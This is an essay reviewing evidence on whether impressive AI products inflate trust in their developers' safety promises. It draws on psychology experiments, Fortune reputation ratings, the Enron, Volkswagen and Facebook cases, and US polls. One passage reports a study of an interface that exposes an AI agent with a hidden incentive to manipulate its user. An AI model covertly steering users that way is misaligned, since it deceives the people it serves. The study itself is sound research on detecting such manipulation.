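An organisation's legal form and profits are distinct from the quality of its product. A developer can lose money on an excellent chatbot, and a user who admires the chatbot may never think about the company's finances. These findings would matter most for people who know the developer mainly from business news.

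The remaining studies tried to reduce suspicion of profit. People became less negative about profit when Bhattacharjee and colleagues prompted them to consider a company's long-run incentives, but a prompt about the short run had no effect. According to Rotterdam School of Management, reminding people that customers share information about companies and use it when they choose also helped. Apparently many people don't think of this unprompted, which is a problem for voluntary commitments because they rely on the fear of a damaged reputation.

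People also associate ethics with weakness. In *The Sustainability Liability*, Luchs, Naylor and colleagues (2010) had students sort phrases as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. Students took about 1.05 seconds per answer when phrases about a powerful product shared a key with phrases about a selfish company (such as "profit at all costs"), and about 1.47 seconds when they shared a key with phrases about an ethical company. The researchers take the faster sorting as a sign that people link power with selfishness and gentleness with ethics.

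Judgements of actual products followed the same pattern. The researchers asked 281 students how durable the average American would think a brand of car tyre was. The average answer was 6.31 out of 9 for ordinary tyres, but only 3.85 for tyres made from recycled rubber and plant-based ingredients. A guarantee that the recycled tyres were strong raised their score to 6.00. So people relied on the stereotype mainly when they had no direct information about strength. In the same way, they might use a product's quality to judge a company's conduct when they have no information about that conduct.

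In another of Luchs and colleagues' studies, people's choices depended on whether they thought anyone was watching. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, the researchers put two hand sanitisers near the entrance to a business school cafeteria and labelled one of them eco-friendly. Over 11 hours, 51 people used one of them. The eco-friendly bottle was chosen by 72% of people when an observer sat in plain view, but by 27% when the observer hid behind a pillar. People who tell a pollster that they would abandon an AI developer over a broken safety promise may likewise be giving the answer that makes them look good.

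Chernev and Blair found that whether people expect ethical products to work less well depends on their values. Kellogg Insight's *Are Customers Skeptical of Eco-friendly Products?* (2021) describes their experiments, in which people with strong environmental values thought sustainable products worked better than ordinary ones, while people with weaker values thought they worked worse. In earlier work, Chernev and Blair cite several other papers that found a link between ethics and weakness, including one by Newman, Gorlin and Dhar (2014), and attribute it to the assumption that a product better in one respect must be worse in another.

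Most of this evidence again concerns how a company's ethics affect judgments of its products. The sorting task is an exception, because someone who associates power with selfishness could as easily infer a selfish company from a powerful product as the reverse. If that happens with AI, the maker of a model famous for its power might seem ruthless, while the maker of a patient and reliable assistant might not. However, Luchs and colleagues had physical strength in mind, and they only speculate that the link extends to services such as aggressive legal representation.

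Experiments on the trade-off between competence and warmth, such as those of Judd and colleagues (2005), are relevant because they vary competence and measure warmth. But they were about social groups, and the trade-off depended on people comparing two groups.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of these experiments shows that a better product makes people believe its maker is more ethical. The two that came closest to testing this don't rule it out either, because Kim barely changed how capable people thought the company was, and Berens and colleagues left people little to infer about its ethics.

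Whether the wine and tooth-whitening results carry over to AI developers depends on what caused them. If people believe that good conduct and good products go together, they should infer each from the other, though not necessarily equally strongly. If the cause is moral approval, as Chernev and Blair argue, it is unclear how a good product would produce the same effect, because people don't morally approve of a program for writing clean code. Donations worked only when the motive seemed sincere, which favours the moral explanation. On balance, the charity experiments are weak evidence that impressive AI products inflate trust in their makers.

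The halo from product to company could be stronger for AI than in the experiments on companies. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has far more experience of its quality than someone who has spent a few minutes reading a table of insurance ratings has of an insurer's. Most users also know little about the developer's conduct, so they have to guess more. And safety is partly a quality of the product itself, unlike a winery's donations, which are unrelated to how it makes its wine.

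A chatbot can also be friendly and patient, like the lecturer in his warm version, and users might come to like it for that reason even if it isn't especially capable. An experimenter comparing an excellent chatbot with a mediocre one would therefore need to make them equally pleasant. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a halo effect from warmth for one from capability.

The effect may also run in the usual direction for AI, so that people who believe a developer is responsible think its chatbot works better, particularly if they can't easily judge the answers. The tooth-whitening experiment suggests that a developer would gain more from an independent report on its safety work than from its own announcements.

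The experiments also measured a different kind of good conduct, mostly in matters such as charity, the environment and the community, whereas AI developers' voluntary commitments concern specific steps, such as testing a model before release. The closest item to such a commitment was Smith and colleagues' statement about accepting lower profits for a clean environment. Someone could easily believe that a company gives generously to charity and still doubt that it would delay a profitable product.

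Finally, a clear halo in one of these experiments could still be a true halo. Smith and colleagues planned a study to separate true from illusory halos for good deeds, using a rating agency's scores for hundreds of firms.

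## Experiments on AI assistants

AI assistants are easier to experiment on than insurance companies, because a researcher can show someone a better or worse version and ask about it minutes later. Several teams have published such experiments since 2025, but in nearly all of them the researchers asked people about the assistant, not the company behind it.

### One function or three

Mao and colleagues came closest to testing whether signs of capability improve people's view of an assistant's character. In July 2026 they had 270 American Reddit users install a browser extension, which they described as a new AI assistant for Reddit. All participants saw the same post about COVID-19 vaccines, with a panel labelled "AI Assistant" beside it. For about half of them, the panel contained only a summary of the post. For the others, it also contained topic tags, a fact-check and a header listing three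 functions. About half of each group also saw a short note explaining why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so participants could read it but had little chance to test the assistant.

Afterwards, the participants rated the assistant's versatility and intelligence, and then its ability, integrity and benevolence. The table shows the effect of showing three functions, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers varied), and how strongly each rating correlated with perceived intelligence.

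| Rating of the assistant | Change when it showed three functions | Correlation with perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Versatility | +0.80 | .58 |
| Intelligence | +0.26 | – |
| Ability | +0.22 | .65 |
| Integrity | +0.18 | .52 |
| Benevolence | +0.08 | .49 |

Only the change in versatility was statistically reliable. The change in intelligence would have been significant on its own (p = .043), but it was not after Mao and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests. Without correction, 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real effects. Benevolence rose by about 0.29 among people who saw the explanatory note, but this was not significant after correction either. The note had no visible effect on perceived intelligence.

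People who thought the assistant was intelligent also tended to think it was honest and had their interests in mind. Perceived intelligence correlated most strongly with perceived ability and least strongly with perceived benevolence, as we would expect if people mostly treat intelligence as a sign of competence.

### Why the two results differ

Perceived intelligence may not cause the trust. Mao and colleagues collected all the ratings in one survey, and people who like AI in general, or who tend to choose high numbers, will give high ratings on everything. Trust could also come first, if people who find an assistant honest then judge it more intelligent.

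The intelligence and integrity questions also overlap. On one of the five intelligence items, people rated the assistant from "irresponsible" to "responsible", which is close to judging its conduct. One of the three integrity items was about whether the assistant gave unbiased information, which partly depends on accuracy. This overlap probably created some of the correlation.

But the experiment is only weak evidence for or against a causal link, because it hardly changed how intelligent people thought the assistant was. If the whole correlation between perceived intelligence and integrity were causal, the 0.26 rise in perceived intelligence should have raised integrity by 0.26 × 0.52, or about 0.13. The actual estimate was 0.18. With 270 people, the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in integrity to a rise of about 0.4. An experiment would need roughly 1,800 people to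 have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.13. The randomised and correlational results therefore don't conflict.

The number of functions an assistant shows is also a poor measure of how well it performs. Both versions of the assistant included a summary of the same post, and the second only added more functions and more text to read. A chatbot user who gets a correct answer to a tax question, by contrast, has evidence that the chatbot did a task well.

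Finally, every trust question was about the assistant, as in "This AI assistant is honest", and the panel didn't carry a well-known company's name. People may well trust the software without extending that trust to its developer. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) describes a study in which Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram of the University of Basel showed people sample conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea. Participants attributed competence, integrity and benevolence to the AI itself, not only to the company behind it. When Conversea used people's names and referred to earlier conversations, participants rated it as more competent and benevolent, but did not rate its integrity significantly higher.

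### Experiments that vary accuracy and quality

Other researchers have tested much larger differences in performance. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant for choosing phone plans that had worked either well or badly. Good performance raised trust by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. Average trust in the medical app was 2.66 out of 7 when it had worked badly and 4.66 when it had worked well.

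That enormous effect is on a single score that averages 12 items, including "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive". The average doesn't show whether people thought the app was more honest or only that it worked. When McGrath and colleagues checked which items went together, "has integrity" grouped with "reliable" and "dependable", while "deceptive" and "underhanded" formed a separate group. This is a hint that people may have been inferring honesty from performance. But they may instead have understood a machine's "integrity" as soundness, like the structural integrity of a bridge, or answered positively and negatively worded items differently.

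The clearest randomised evidence of a spillover comes from Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*. In 2023 they showed 1,072 US adults a false claim that falling gun ownership had reduced violent crime in Kentucky, followed by a correction from an AI fact-checker. They told some participants that the system was 97% accurate and others that it was 67% accurate. Those who heard the higher figure rated the fact-checker about 0.36 standard deviations more reliable and about 0.22 standard deviations less biased. The difference in perceived bias appeared even though all the participants had learned that a non-partisan group funded the system.

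This could still be a sensible inference, because a fact-checker that gets a third of its answers wrong has more opportunity to favour one side. Amaddio and colleagues also distinguish bias (a skewed perspective) from an intention to deceive, so a fall in perceived bias is only loose evidence of a rise in perceived integrity. Participants' politics affected their ratings of reliability about as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy did. Supporters of gun control thought less of the system, which had corrected a false claim that favoured their side.

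Better quality doesn't always spread even that far. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, compared how 306 people judged AI translations that were either easy to read or more faithful to the original. For simple stories, the faithful versions got higher ratings for quality, and people also thought the system more intelligent and trusted it more to do the task. They were not reliably more willing to give it personal information. (For difficult literary prose they didn't notice the better translation in the first place.)

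Willingness to share personal information is arguably closer to trust in a developer's conduct than any rating of honesty, because it depends on what somebody will do with the data. Here too, people who trusted the system more were more willing to disclose, with associations of .36 to .57 across six kinds of information. But even if those associations were causal, the expected effect of better translations on willingness would be too small for a study of 306 people to detect, which is the same problem as with the three functions.

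### When people know the intentions

If an assistant's intentions are known, they seem to matter more than its skill. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave 400 US residents ten tokens each, worth a penny apiece, and let them send any number to another player. The researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return some or keep them all. Participants read that this player was a human or an AI agent, a partner who "wants what's best for you" or a self-interested opponent, and rated 10/10 or 1/10 for skill.

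Good intentions raised the average number of tokens sent from 4.16 to 6.31, and high skill raised it from 4.89 to 5.56. For AI players alone, good intentions raised the average from 3.47 to 6.32. Skill had about the same effect whether or not the player had good intentions, so it didn't make up for bad intentions or make them noticeably more alarming.

Companies don't announce that they are acting in their own interest, so chatbot users have to guess at their intentions. Samson and Zaleskiewicz asked participants how friendly and trustworthy the other player seemed, but used the answers to check that participants had taken in the stated intentions. Comparing the answers for skilled and unskilled players would have directly tested whether skill makes someone seem friendlier and more trustworthy.

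Researchers have also found a large spillover in the other direction, from ethics to reliability. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes the tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate its user. People who saw the tactics exposed rated the agent 0.85 standard deviations less ethical and 0.78 less reliable than people who didn't. The lower reliability rating is probably correct, since an agent that is steering its user gives worse advice. Their intention to rely on the advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower, a smaller difference. As with the students who disapproved of the insurance company's investments, the effect on people's ethical judgement was larger than the effect on their willingness to use the product.

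### Trust in the company

One experiment did measure trust in AI companies. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore grade 40 invented companies each, in February 2024, and discarded the first 13 grades as practice. Five short statements described every company. A company with the worst version of all five got a grade of about 2.9. Improving one statement at a time added the following:

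| Change in the description | Added to the grade |
|---|---|
| Full explanations of how its AI works, instead of none | 1.82 |
| Envisions benefits for society and listens to customers, instead of neither | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards, instead of its own | 0.62 |
| AI copes with a variety of complex environments, instead of only standard ones | 0.14 |

Openness counted 13 times as much as performance. If trust in AI companies worked this way in daily life, developers would gain very little trust by building better models.

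There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The weakest product still did its job in standard conditions, and Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed this was all they would need. Reading that a system handles complex environments is also very different from having it fix a spreadsheet. Most importantly, each description stated the company's conduct as fact, so participants had no need to infer it from the product. Berens and colleagues' experiment on financial services had the same problem. And since participants in Prissé and colleagues' study gave a single rating for trust, the small effect of performance could reflect only a belief in the company's skill.

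Participants trusted a company less when it followed only its own rules than when it followed national or international ones, which suggests that they discount rules a company sets for itself, such as voluntary commitments.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given some people a better AI product and others a worse one, then asked whether they believed the developer's safety claims, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

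Participants would spend a week using an AI assistant for their own tasks. The developer would be invented, because a real developer's reputation would affect how much participants trusted it. Half of the participants would get a strong model and half a weak one, both with the same conversational style. The researchers would have to assign the models themselves. Heavy users of AI tend to trust it more, but they chose to use it heavily, so their trust may have come before their use.

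All participants would then read the developer's promises, such as testing whether each model can help with cyberattacks and not releasing any that fail the test. A third would read nothing else. Another third would also read an independent report that the developer had kept its past promises, and the rest would read that it had broken them.

The main questions would ask participants for the probability that the company really runs the tests and the probability that it would hold back a model that failed. Existing surveys could supply further questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* asked whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and separately whether they trust the creators of an AI to control it. The scale in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measures moral trust (truthful, has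 integrity, has goodwill) separately from performance trust (capable, dependable), but it would need rewording to ask about a company. A questionnaire in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to asking about the developer, with an item on whether the system "was developed with good intentions".

Suppose that, among people who read only the company's promises, users of the strong model are more confident that the company would hold back a dangerous model. This halo might be a true one, since nobody knows how closely capability and conduct go together among developers. To rule that out, the experimenters can add a group and tell its members that the company makes both models, show them both models' test scores, and explain that a lottery decided which model they got. The quality of the model they used then carries no information about the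 company. If users of the strong model in this group still trusted the company's promises more, the whole difference would be illusory halo.

If the difference stayed just as large among people who had read a report on the company's conduct, especially the report of broken promises, that would be a second sign of illusory halo, of the strong kind Nisbett and Wilson described.

People who keep the two judgements apart would rate the strong model as far more capable, and might well think its maker more competent at running tests. But they would give the same odds as everyone else that the company would hold back a model that failed its tests. Lower odds would favour the mechanisms in which people take success as a sign of greed or capability as a sign of danger.

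Finding no difference would be informative only if the strong model had clearly impressed people, which three functions on a Reddit page did not, and if the study had enough participants. Detecting a halo of 0.2 standard deviations among people who read only the promises would take about 800 participants. Showing that such a halo disappears once people have read a report would take about 3,100 across the two groups.

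## Reputation and actual conduct in other industries

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can look to older industries and compare a company's reputation for good conduct with what outsiders find when they investigate it. These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because success is not randomly assigned. But they involve real companies and include an independent measure of conduct, which researchers need to tell true halo from illusory halo.

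### Fortune's ratings

Much of this research uses Fortune magazine's survey of corporate reputations, which has run since the early 1980s. Executives, directors and financial analysts score the large companies in their own industry from 0 (poor) to 10 (excellent). The American version asked about eight qualities: management, products, innovativeness, value as a long-term investment, financial soundness, ability to attract talented people, use of assets, and responsibility to the community and the environment. A company's overall score was the average of the eight. The global version adds a ninth, how well the company does business internationally. The 2024 survey covered 660 companies, according to Fortune's *Methodology for World's Most Admired Companies (2024)*.

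*Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortune's Most Admired Companies* (Brown and Perry, 1994) found that companies' earlier financial results heavily influenced their Fortune ratings. Profits can reasonably raise a company's score for financial soundness, but they also seem to raise its score for responsibility. *An Investigation of Real Versus Perceived CSP in S&P-500 Firms* (Liston-Heyes and Ceton, 2009) cites research in which financial performance explained up to 44% of the variation in responsibility scores.

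Brown and Perry proposed correcting the ratings by subtracting the part of each rating that the company's finances predict. This removes true halo along with illusory halo. If profitable companies do treat their neighbours better, the correction discards accurate information.

Later studies found that companies' finances had a weaker influence on their reputations. In *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011) used more recent ratings than Brown and Perry's 1991 survey and found a far weaker link between finances and overall scores. In *The impact of prior firm financial performance on subsequent corporate reputation*, Hammond and Slocum (1996) compared the finances of 149 companies in the 1980s with their reputations in 1993. Two financial measures explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in reputation,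 though the gap of several years may partly explain this.

Raters also respond to conduct. *Corporate social responsibility behaviors and corporate reputation* (2018) found that financial performance contributed most to a company's place on the "most admired" list, but some kinds of responsible behaviour also helped.

Rosenzweig tells much the same story about the computer maker Dell as about Cisco. Dell topped Fortune's list in February 2005, but two years later, after its performance had slumped, commentators called it complacent. Rosenzweig advises asking what we would think of a company's culture if we didn't know how well the company was doing.

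Profit is an indirect measure of product quality, which Fortune's raters scored separately. *Here's How a Company Can Become One of the World's Most Admired* (Tkaczyk, 2016) lists the ten companies with the best scores for products and the ten with the best scores for community responsibility, out of 340 that Fortune ranked in 2016. Two companies, Walt Disney and the aluminium producer Alcoa, were in both lists. If the two qualities were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.3 companies. Fortune's *World's Most Admired companies ranked by key attributes* (2015) shows that four companies were in both lists the year before. So raters who thought highly of a company's products also tended to think it responsible, whether or not they were right.

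The technology companies are an exception. Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook were among the ten best for products in both years, but none of them made the top ten for community responsibility in either. In 2016 Apple came first for products and placed in every category except community responsibility. Raters linked good products much more closely with innovation than with community responsibility, and seven of the ten companies with the best products that year were also among the ten most innovative.

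In 2016, raters in Fortune's "Most Admired Companies" survey clearly distinguished Apple's products from its responsibility. This counts against a common description of the survey, which Collins gives in *Assessing business performance* when he argues that people who answer nine questions about a company "just give their general impression nine times". His example is Apple, which came first on all nine qualities in 2013 (MacRumors, *Apple Tops Fortune's 'Most Admired Companies' List For Sixth Year Running*, 2013). But raters score their own industry, so they may have been comparing Apple only with other computer makers.

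The people rating Apple could still have been showing a halo effect. Even if Apple came eleventh for responsibility in 2016, it might have come two hundredth had its phones been poor.

### Reputation compared with an outside audit

Liston-Heyes and Ceton tested whether companies' reputations for responsibility are accurate. They compared Fortune's 2002 scores for responsibility to the community and the environment with an audit by KLD, a research firm that assessed companies for ethical investors. KLD's analysts answered 54 yes-or-no questions about each company, covering strengths such as generous giving and concerns such as hazardous waste. Liston-Heyes and Ceton combined the answers into one score, then ranked the 242 large US companies that appeared in both sources.

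Some companies' two ranks were far apart (1 is best, and half ranks are ties):

| Company | Rank for reputation | Rank in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Winn-Dixie (supermarkets) | 3 | 171.5 |
| Allstate (insurance) | 70.5 | 224 |
| Albertson's (supermarkets) | 112 | 116.5 |
| Whirlpool (household appliances) | 241 | 44 |

The correlation between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was only 0.14. This means that for two companies picked at random, the rankings would agree about which was more responsible roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company's two ranks were 69 places apart on average, compared with about 81 if the rankings were unrelated.

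A low correlation between reputation and audit ranks isn't enough to show a halo effect, because the differences could be random. A halo effect would consistently make successful companies look better than they are. Liston-Heyes and Ceton therefore compared each company's two ranks to calculate how overrated it was, and used a regression to find which characteristics were associated with being overrated. Among the 203 companies with complete data, eight characteristics, including size, profitability, financial risk and press coverage, together explained 27% of the variation.

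More profitable companies were more overrated. Each extra percentage point of return on assets (annual profit as a share of everything the company owns) was associated with about 2.8 more places of overrating (margin of error roughly 1.5 to 4). A difference of one standard deviation in return on assets, 7.6 points, corresponds to 21 places. Bigger companies were also more overrated, by about two-thirds of a place for each extra $1 billion of annual sales. Financial risk and press coverage made no reliable difference.

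A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the comparison should be read with caution. Liston-Heyes and Ceton acknowledge that the audit is disputed. Its yes-or-no questions can't separate a small problem from a huge one. The audit also covers how a company treats its employees and customers, while Fortune asked only about the community and the environment. It counts product quality and innovation as strengths, too.

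Errors in the audit could also make a halo effect appear where there is none. Suppose profitable companies do behave better, and Fortune's raters judge their conduct perfectly. If the audit contains a lot of random error, it will place many profitable companies nearer the middle of its ranking than they deserve. They will then look overrated, although their reputations are accurate. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise, which averages out in a large sample, from bias, which doesn't. Here, noise in the audit biases the comparison, and adding more companies would not remove that bias.

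Liston-Heyes and Ceton also contradict themselves about polluting industries, such as energy and utilities. They report in their abstract and one of their conclusions that Fortune's raters were harsher on these companies than the audit was, but in their results and another conclusion they report that the raters were more lenient.

The contradiction makes it unclear which rank they subtracted from which. They describe the gap as the Fortune rank minus the audit rank, but their printed examples show the audit rank minus the Fortune rank. If the regression used the numbers as printed, the main finding would reverse, and profitable companies would be underrated.

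It is more likely, though, that Fortune's raters were lenient towards polluters, because they compare an oil company with other oil companies, whereas its audit score is lowered by pollution that a bank would never produce. The estimates for profit and pollution have the same sign, so if the raters were lenient on polluters, they also overrated profitable companies. The direction of the main finding is therefore probably correct.

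This finding is still about profit, which is only a stand-in for product quality. A company can make a lot of money because it has few competitors. The raters were also business people, who may see profit as a sign of merit, whereas the Americans Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed associated profit with harm.

### Enron

The cases of Enron and Volkswagen can show how a company's admirers come to believe its claims about its conduct. Both are examples of CSR-washing, or claiming more social or environmental responsibility than a company practises.

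Enron, a Houston energy company, grew from a gas pipeline operator into the largest trader of gas and electricity in the United States. Before it collapsed, Fortune named it the most innovative company in the magazine's survey six years in a row (Los Angeles Times, 2002). *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints Fortune's coverage, which gave the company an overall score of 8.29 in February 2001, far ahead of the next pipeline company's 6.86.

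Some experts took Enron's past success as a reason not to worry about what they couldn't see. When Enron announced that it would trade internet capacity, an analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston compared it to Babe Ruth saying he could hit a particular pitcher. In March 2001 Fortune reported that even professional analysts couldn't work out how Enron made its money. One at Goldman Sachs replied that people might as well call Michael Jordan a black box because they don't know what he will score each quarter. (Analysts also had a commercial reason to be polite, because investment banks competed for Enron's business.)

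These remarks fit the belief that an organisation good at one thing is good at everything, but both analysts were talking about Enron's competence, not vouching for its honesty.

Enron publicly vouched for its own ethics. In July 2000 its chairman, Kenneth Lay, introduced a 64-page code of ethics by telling employees to do business "in a moral and honest manner" (Lay (2000), in *From Enron's Code of Ethics*). Enron also promised in its *Statement of Human Rights Principles* to deal with customers openly and sincerely. But in an internal review of its goals for 2000, Enron recorded that it had launched a corporate responsibility programme "to manage reputation risk with the NGO community". The same slides list the completion of Project Raptor, a scheme to protect reported earnings from losses on the company's investments.

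Investors who specialised in ethical companies also trusted Enron. It was in the Domini 400 Social Index, and the ethical investment firm Calvert added it to its own index less than a year before the bankruptcy. Enron was also the largest holding of Pax World Balanced, the oldest socially responsible fund in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Enron's ex-role*. Trillium Asset Management, in *Ten Responses to the Enron Crisis for Socially Responsible Investors*, admitted that it had held Enron shares for clients and not sold them fast enough.

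According to the environmental magazine Grist, however, these investors liked Enron's emphasis on natural gas and wind power, so they may not have been swayed by its cleverness. If so, they inferred one kind of good conduct from another, as the students in Smith and colleagues' study did.

Enron used partnerships run by its own staff to hide losses. Project Raptor relied largely on Enron's own shares to cover the losses it was supposed to insure against, so the protection disappeared when the share price fell. An investigation for Enron's board found that the company had overstated its earnings by nearly $1 billion (Dawn, *Enron executives skewered in report*, 2002) and that several employees had enriched themselves by tens of millions of dollars (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002).

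Warnings about Enron had been in print for years. In 1996, the year Enron's competitors voted it the most innovative company in the country, Fortune reported complaints about its aggressive accounting. The article about its incomprehensible finances came out two weeks after the score of 8.29. By September 2001, Fortune had noted that Enron reported $810 million in profit for the first half of the year while its operations used $1.3 billion in cash. News of the partnerships forced Enron to correct its accounts that autumn, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

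Enron complicates the idea that capability creates undeserved trust, because people admired the company partly for made-up profits that made it look more capable than it was. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is harder to fool in this way, since they can see whether it works.

### Volkswagen

Many of Enron's profits were fictitious, but Volkswagen sold real cars, and people admired its engineering. In the first half of 2015, it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Its diesel cars accelerated briskly and used little fuel.

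In the United States, Volkswagen advertised these cars as "clean diesel". Green Car Journal gave its Green Car of the Year award to a diesel Jetta for 2009 and to a diesel from Audi, a Volkswagen brand, for 2010. In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which ranks companies for investors, named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable carmaker.

About a week later, on September 18, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in the cars detected when a laboratory was testing them and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

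The discovery came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. It expected the tests, on two Volkswagens and a BMW, to show how clean American diesels were. The BMW mostly met the emissions standard, but one of the Volkswagens exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and confessed only when regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year.

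Drivers of Volkswagen's diesels could judge acceleration and fuel consumption for themselves, but they couldn't measure nitrogen oxides, just as chatbot users can't see a developer's safety tests. The cheating also improved the product, because Volkswagen's engineers had not found a way to meet the American emissions limit and still build a car that enough customers would want at the price. Someone who knew how hard the problem was might have been suspicious of such a good diesel at such a low price.

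It is less clear that the quality of the cars caused people to believe the environmental claims. The sustainability index relied heavily on questionnaires that companies filled in, so Volkswagen may have earned its top rank by describing its policies well. Car buyers may simply have believed the advertisements and the official test results. To attribute this trust to a halo effect, we would need evidence that people would have been more sceptical of the same claims from a company that made worse cars.

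### Facebook

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) is a contrasting case, because billions of people use its products and many of them distrust it. Business people, however, thought highly of it. Fortune's raters ranked it tenth for product quality in 2015 and eighth in 2016, and in 2017 it tied with Microsoft for ninth place in the overall list (MacRumors, 2017).

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users without their permission. A personality quiz had collected data on the people who took it and on their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. When the Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, surveyed Facebook users in 2017, 79% said the company was committed to protecting their personal information. In April 2018, 28% said so.

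Trust in Facebook fell after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, but use of the product barely changed. Facebook had 2.2 billion monthly users when the story broke and 2.3 billion at the end of the year. Distrust was still high in November 2021, when 72% of American internet users in a Washington Post and Schar School poll said they had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their data responsibly.

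Facebook's hugely successful product therefore did not protect its reputation for good conduct once its misconduct was widely known. That counts against a large halo effect of the strong kind, but it fits the idea that people infer a company's conduct from its product when they have little other information. The 79% who trusted Facebook in 2017 may have been doing this, though they might have trusted a less impressive social network just as much.

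Facebook is an imperfect test, though, because people may use a social network heavily without admiring it, simply because their friends are there. A chatbot's usefulness depends less on whether friends use it, so regular use is probably a better sign that someone thinks it is good. Distrust of Facebook could also have been worse if the product had been bad.

Facebook's users also illustrate Duenser and Douglas's point that people can rely on a product while distrusting its supplier. Even if a good reputation reduces the money or customers a company loses after wrongdoing, people may stop believing that the company behaves well.

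### How often admiration misleads

Enron and Volkswagen are well-known cases because of their scandals, so they can't show how often admired companies turn out to be dishonest. Rosenzweig criticises popular business books for a similar mistake. *In Search of Excellence*, a bestseller from 1982, picked 43 outstanding American companies and looked for habits they shared. Because it included only successes, it couldn't show whether failing companies had the same habits. Of the 35 companies with available data, 30 became less profitable over the next five years.

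A collection of scandals has the same flaw in reverse. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 5 of every 100 admired companies cheat, and 15 of every 100 others do. People would then be right to trust admired companies more. Anyone looking for admired companies that cheat would still find five in every hundred, and those five would probably get more press coverage than the fifteen among the others, since the fall of a respected company makes a better story.

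A fairer method is to pick the companies before knowing what happened to them. In February 2015, four companies were in Fortune's top ten for both products and community responsibility: Walt Disney, Whole Foods, Nestlé and Wells Fargo. In September 2016, American regulators announced that employees of Wells Fargo, a bank, had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, over a period of years that included the time of the ratings. Four companies are far too few to estimate how often highly rated companies do such things, and we would also need to know how many companies with worse reputations did something comparable.

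Liston-Heyes and Ceton's comparison largely avoids this problem because it includes companies that never had a scandal. It also measures the average gap between reputation and conduct, and identifies the companies where the two differ. Despite its disputed audit and its reliance on profit, it provides better evidence than the cases do that success can inflate a reputation for responsibility.

A stronger study would measure product quality through independent tests, ask ordinary customers about each company's conduct, and compare their answers with several separate audits. If the audits agreed, random error in any one of them would be less of a concern.

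Researchers could measure the correlation between product quality and company conduct for cars or household appliances, where there are many companies and decades of test results. It would be much harder for AI because there are few leading developers. With 12 companies and a measured correlation of 0.2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

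## Surveys of trust in AI companies

Surveys measure what the public thinks of AI developers, not how the developers behave. Most people in the United States say they have little trust in AI companies. A halo effect can exist even when trust is low, so looking for one requires comparing trust across years, between keen users and everyone else, and between developers.

### Current levels of trust

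Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude, commissioned the largest survey. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in what people think of AI companies, but this result is unfavorable to them. The survey's findings on regulation call for more caution, because Anthropic is proposing mandatory safety testing and benefits if the public seems to agree.

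In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on September 30, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot.

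Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether various industries do more good or more harm. For AI companies, 27% said more good, 37% said more harm and 37% said about equal. By comparison, 38% said banks do more good, and 7% said the same of tobacco companies.

AI companies sometimes do better than the government in surveys of trust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult in May 2026. Each institution's score was the share of respondents who said it can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who said it can't. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government scored −28. In Pew's survey, too, more people lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (67%) than lacked confidence in the companies.

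The wording probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic asked who should be trusted to make decisions, and a person may think a developer is careful but still believe someone else should make those decisions. Its 15% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe that developers behave well.

Questions about motives measure that belief more directly, and the answers are just as unfavorable to the companies. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 9% of respondents thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 43% thought they mainly wanted to help themselves, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. The other third weren't sure.

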